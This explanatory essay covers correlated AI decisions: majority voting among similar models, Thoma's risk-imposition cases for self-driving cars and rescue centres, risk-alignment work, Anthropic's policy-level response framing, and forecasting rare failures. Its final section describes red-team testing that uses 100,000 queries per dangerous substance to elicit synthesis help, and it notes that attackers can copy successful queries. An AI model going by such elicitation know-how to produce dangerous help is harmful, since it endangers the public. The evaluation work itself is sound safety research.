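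Majority votes among models are less accurate when the models make the same mistakes. If 15 independent models were each right 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right 95% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 91% correctly. For 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images. Voting beat the best model by only 0.4 percentage points, partly because five models from one family could outvote it with the same mistake.

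Some pairs of models are much less alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between leading judges and judges whose weights are public. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although another group of models averaged 0.90. Someone assembling a panel can therefore look for models that differ, but may have to accept weaker ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* warns that the panel with the most independent evidence doesn't always give the most accurate vote.

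Even with an accurate average correlation, it is possible to underestimate the risk that every model fails at once. The 15 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* were all wrong on 3.3% of the questions. A standard formula that attributes their correlation of 0.46 to a single shared factor predicts 0.11%, about a thirtieth of the actual rate. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model from each company.

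## Artificial agents that make the same choice many times

A driver who decides whether to swerve decides for one car on one occasion, while whoever programs a self-driving car decides for every copy of it in every situation of the same kind. Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this difference can change what the car ought to do, even if the copies never affect one another.

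Thoma considers artificial agents that make decisions without continuous human input but are not morally responsible for them, and so act as proxies for people. A self-driving car might stand in for its user, who would otherwise have faced the choice, or for its designer or a regulator, who can control many cars at once. The moral proxy problem, as Thoma calls it, is the question of whom the agent should stand in for.

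### Rescues and lane changes

In Thoma's main case, a computerised rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The risky rescue saves 1.5 people on average, so a centre that maximises the expected number of lives saved will choose it. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

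A designer might settle a hundred independent choices of this kind at once. If the centres always choose the certain rescue, they save 100 people. If they always choose the risky one, they save 150 on average, and they save fewer than 100 only if at most 33 of the hundred attempts succeed. Thoma puts the chance of that below 0.5%, and it is in fact about 0.04%. Each risky rescue saves either two more people than the certain one or one fewer, so this is Samuelson's bet with lives in place of hundreds of dollars. Thoma concludes that always choosing the certain rescue would be unreasonably cautious, and that the designer should therefore make each centre risk neutral.

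The number of choices the designer needs depends heavily on the odds. Thoma also mentions a version in which the risky rescue has only a 34% chance of saving three people, which still saves slightly more than one person on average.

| Rescues settled together | Chance that the risky rule saves fewer, 50% success | Chance that the risky rule saves fewer, 34% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
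| 10 | 17% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 46% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 8% |

With a 34% success rate, the chance that the risky rescue saves fewer people overall than the safe one falls below 0.5% only after about 33,500 rescues. A designer who follows Buchak's rule with squared weights would switch to the risky rescue at three repetitions if the success rate is 50%, but at about 1,600 if it is 34%. To rely on the long run, she therefore has to estimate how often the choice will arise, and that estimate can determine which rescue she chooses.

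In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while another car comes up behind it in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills the two people in the other car. Thoma considers 100,000 independent instances of this choice.

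| Rule | Average deaths | Standard deviation | Chance of crossing 250 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in lane | 300 | 17 | 0.14% (fewer than 250) |
| Always change lanes | 200 | 20 | 0.7% (more than 250) |

(Thoma reports the 0.14% figure as less than 0.1%.) If the results under the two rules are independent, changing lanes has only about a 0.01% chance of killing more people.

This case is a weaker example of reasonable caution. Changing lanes kills fewer people on average and is less likely to kill anyone. Even for a single car, both 5% CVaR and Buchak's rule with squared weights recommend it. Someone who maximises expected utility would stay in lane only if she counted two deaths as more than three times as bad as one. Drivers who would stay in lane may be reluctant to steer into a danger they could have left alone, which is a different concern from risk. Thoma excludes that concern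 by stipulating that all other morally relevant factors are equal.

### Whether the agent should stand in for users or designers

Designers usually give an artificial agent an objective function, which scores outcomes, and build the agent to maximise the average score. Thoma points out that this rules out caution about the score itself, so it suits the designer's perspective better than the user's. But many writers on the ethics of self-driving cars start from the user's perspective. Thoma cites as an example MIT's Moral Machine website, which asked people around the world how one car should act in one emergency.

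The two perspectives often agree. If every driver picks a selfish setting for her car, all may be worse off than if an altruistic setting were compulsory, so each has a reason to let a designer or regulator choose. Thoma's two cases don't have this structure. A cautious user gains nothing by her own standards when the designer imposes risk neutrality, because the odds and outcomes of her choice stay the same.

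One argument for the user's perspective appeals to liberal neutrality, the principle that policymakers and powerful companies should not impose one side of a reasonable disagreement. People reasonably differ in how much risk they accept, so designers could let users adjust a risk setting, as some philosophers have proposed for ethical settings. Another argument is that it seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a decision that she didn't control and that makes sense only across thousands of cases. She may also have to live with the memory of witnessing the accident.

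On the other hand, the designer does settle thousands of choices. To copy each user's caution, she would have to disregard a near-certain increase in total deaths, and it would then seem unfair to blame her for that total. Thoma also draws on an argument about moral luck by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Two people may use identical cars in the same way, but only one of the cars happens to encounter a pedestrian who stumbles. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would therefore hold all users collectively responsible. Thoma adds that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid the unfairness of blaming only the unlucky user. However, adopting the designer's perspective gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

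Thoma doesn't choose between the two perspectives and suggests that the right one may depend on the context, but she insists that a designer has to adopt one or the other. This is a problem for the popular view that users and designers share responsibility, because one of them will then share the blame for a choice that was not justified from their own perspective.

Liberal neutrality seems least persuasive in the cases Thoma uses. A person who chooses a cautious setting for her own savings bears the consequences, but whoever chooses one for a rescue centre is deciding for strangers. Those strangers have a reason to want the risky rescue even if the choice arises only once. Suppose a person knows she will be one of the four victims, with an equal chance of being each. Her chance of survival is 25% with the certain rescue and 37.5% with the risky one. She will either live or die, so every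 sensible attitude to risk favours the larger chance of living. The same reasoning favours changing lanes, which lowers her risk of death from 0.1% to about 0.07% if she is equally likely to be any of the three people in danger.

This argument doesn't depend on repetition or independence, but it assumes that the victims should be treated as though they could equally well have been in one another's places. Thoma sets aside questions about how fairly a choice distributes risk.

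### Testing the case for risk-neutral designers

Thoma's argument for designers depends on a better total being nearly certain. She states that this requires the instances to be independent, but artificial agents of the same type are especially likely to violate that condition. Suppose the success rate of the risky rescue could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. If a programmer simulates a hundred rescues and draws a new rate for each one, the risky rule still has a 0.04% chance of saving fewer people. If she draws one rate for all hundred, the chance is about 17%.

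That detail can change the answer. The single rate is more realistic if every centre uses the same software to estimate the odds, because an error in the software then affects every rescue, just as the unknown bias of a shared coin affects every toss. A designer who values every life equally will still prefer the risky rule, since its average is unchanged, but she can no longer defend it by saying that it will almost certainly do better.

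The stakes in each instance must also be small compared with the total. Suppose a rule saves one extra life each time it runs, but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that kills 500,000 people. It saves a net average of one life for every two runs. The chance that it kills more people than it saves is 1% over 10,000 runs and 8% over a million, when three disasters are enough to outweigh all the lives saved. Over ten million runs, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Repetition can therefore raise the chance of a net loss before lowering it, and a designer who expects a million runs could reasonably be cautious.

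Thoma's argument also assumes that gains to some people make up for losses to others. This is plausible for an agent whose choices save lives, but not for every artificial agent. Suppose an automated financial adviser serves a million people, each with $10,000 in savings. It can leave the money alone or make a separate investment for each client, with an even chance of gaining $8,000 or losing $6,000. Across all the clients, the investments are almost certain to gain about $1 billion. But about half a million clients will each lose $6,000, and unless the clients share their winnings, the near-certain total gain doesn't reduce the risk to any one of them. A client with logarithmic utility would refuse the investment.

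Even when rescues are independent and lives count equally, some cautious designers would not become risk neutral. A designer with constant absolute risk aversion of more than 0.48 per life saved will choose the certain rescue however many times the choice recurs. She would also rather save two people for certain than take an even chance of saving everyone on Earth. Few people would want a rescue service to follow that rule, so this exception barely weakens Thoma's conclusion.

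### Adjustable attitudes to risk

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) takes up the same problem for AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The report, produced by the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, compares two kinds of system. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant should when answering someone's email. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool fixes or narrowly limits the tool's attitude to risk, though users may be able to choose among several tools with published track records.

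Retirement funds are their model for the second kind. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14% along the way, and to $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44%. Savers can choose between the portfolios, but no option is entirely stocks or entirely bonds.

A menu like this is a sensible compromise when users mainly risk their own money or time. It helps less with Thoma's rescue centre, because the people at risk don't get to choose from the menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have duties to everyone their systems affect, and may have to exclude reckless settings even when a user wants one.

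When a developer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seat belts are broken. She may fix them without asking her passengers, even if this makes them late, but she needs their permission to drive with the belts broken. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution also harms people, by depriving them of chances to gain, and that giving losses more weight than missed gains already presupposes risk aversion. This objection is stronger for investments than for seat belts, because later gains can make up for lost money but not for a serious injury.

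Clatterbuck and colleagues think automation may make caution less reasonable. If AI systems let people make an important kind of choice many more times, even cautious people may start to act like expected-utility maximisers. But the researchers also warn that automated systems often behave alike, and that a few companies' models may come to make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. These developments work against each other, because correlated choices reduce the risk of a bad total less than independent ones do.

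Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a fatal crash in 2018 that shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while a test driver was supervising it. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and the car warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a company can protect itself from legal liability in this way without escaping moral responsibility. The case supports Thoma's worry about blaming users for decisions that designers made.

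### One response for everyone who might ask

A chatbot developer faces the designer's problem whenever she decides how the chatbot should answer a kind of message. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic wants Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to look for the best response to all of them.

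In Anthropic's example, many people send Claude the same message, asking which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can probably tell them what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant if someone asks for detailed instructions for making such a gas, because that wording suggests a harmful purpose.

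Whether Claude should do a task depends on the possible harm and benefit as well as the share of senders with bad intentions. Anthropic says some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the result to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the tasks can do little damage or the remaining senders benefit greatly.

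If benefits and harms simply add up, considering all the senders leads to the same decision as considering one, as with the machine that very rarely causes damage. A risk-neutral agent can therefore refuse because of one sender in a million, provided the possible harm is large enough. Considering all the senders still helps the agent avoid treating such a small risk as zero.

It also reflects the fact that Claude usually can't verify who sent a message, so it can't give honest senders one answer and everyone else another. Similarly, the absent-minded driver couldn't tell his two junctions apart, so he couldn't plan a different choice for each.

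Considering the whole policy matters more when effects don't simply add up. For example, a user may split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent, and judging each part separately would miss the danger. Anthropic describes Claude as in "an unusually repeated game" with respect to honesty, because a lie that seems kind in one conversation could damage many other people's trust. A model that nudges a very large number of people toward the same opinion could also make their views more alike, whereas one person nudging a friend has only a slight effect on society.

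This guidance concerns whose interests Claude should consider when it can't tell the senders apart, whereas Thoma asks how cautious a designer should be about the total result. A developer could accept Anthropic's exercise and still be either cautious or risk neutral about the total.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

To evaluate such a policy, a developer needs to know how often it will fail. Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used language models process billions a day. If a thousand tests produce no failures, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same queries by measuring how close each one comes to causing a failure.

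The elicitation probability is the chance that a model's answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. Because a model's answers vary, a query it nearly always refuses may still produce that behaviour once in 10,000 attempts. The method uses the queries with the highest probabilities to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
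2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n should exceed. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

If Q(n) is that score, the fitted line is

ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

where a is negative. The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have the shape called a Gumbel distribution, for which this line is approximately straight.

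The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The magnitude of the exponent then shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Forecast success rate of the worst query |
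|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, but the forecast implies that a million queries would include one that produces a failure about once in every 15 attempts. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to cause a failure.

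The main test used 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to obtain instructions for making that substance. For two Claude models and the base models behind them, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

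| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average factor of more than 3,000. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong, which matters for a developer who makes one forecast before one release. Its errors tend to be overestimates, which are safer because a forecast that is too low would give her false confidence. Jones and colleagues warn that a line based on only ten queries is sensitive to which queries are in the test, and that a small test may not reach the extreme part of the tail.

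The test also measured something narrower than the harm developers fear. For most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because this takes much less work than collecting many answers and checking whether they are useful. A model might give dangerous help in different words.

The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers don't learn from their attempts. But once someone finds a query that succeeds once in 15 attempts, others can copy it, and a query that was one in a million may become common. Using queries from a trial release would make the test more realistic, but Jones and colleagues note that it would not capture changes in what people ask over time.
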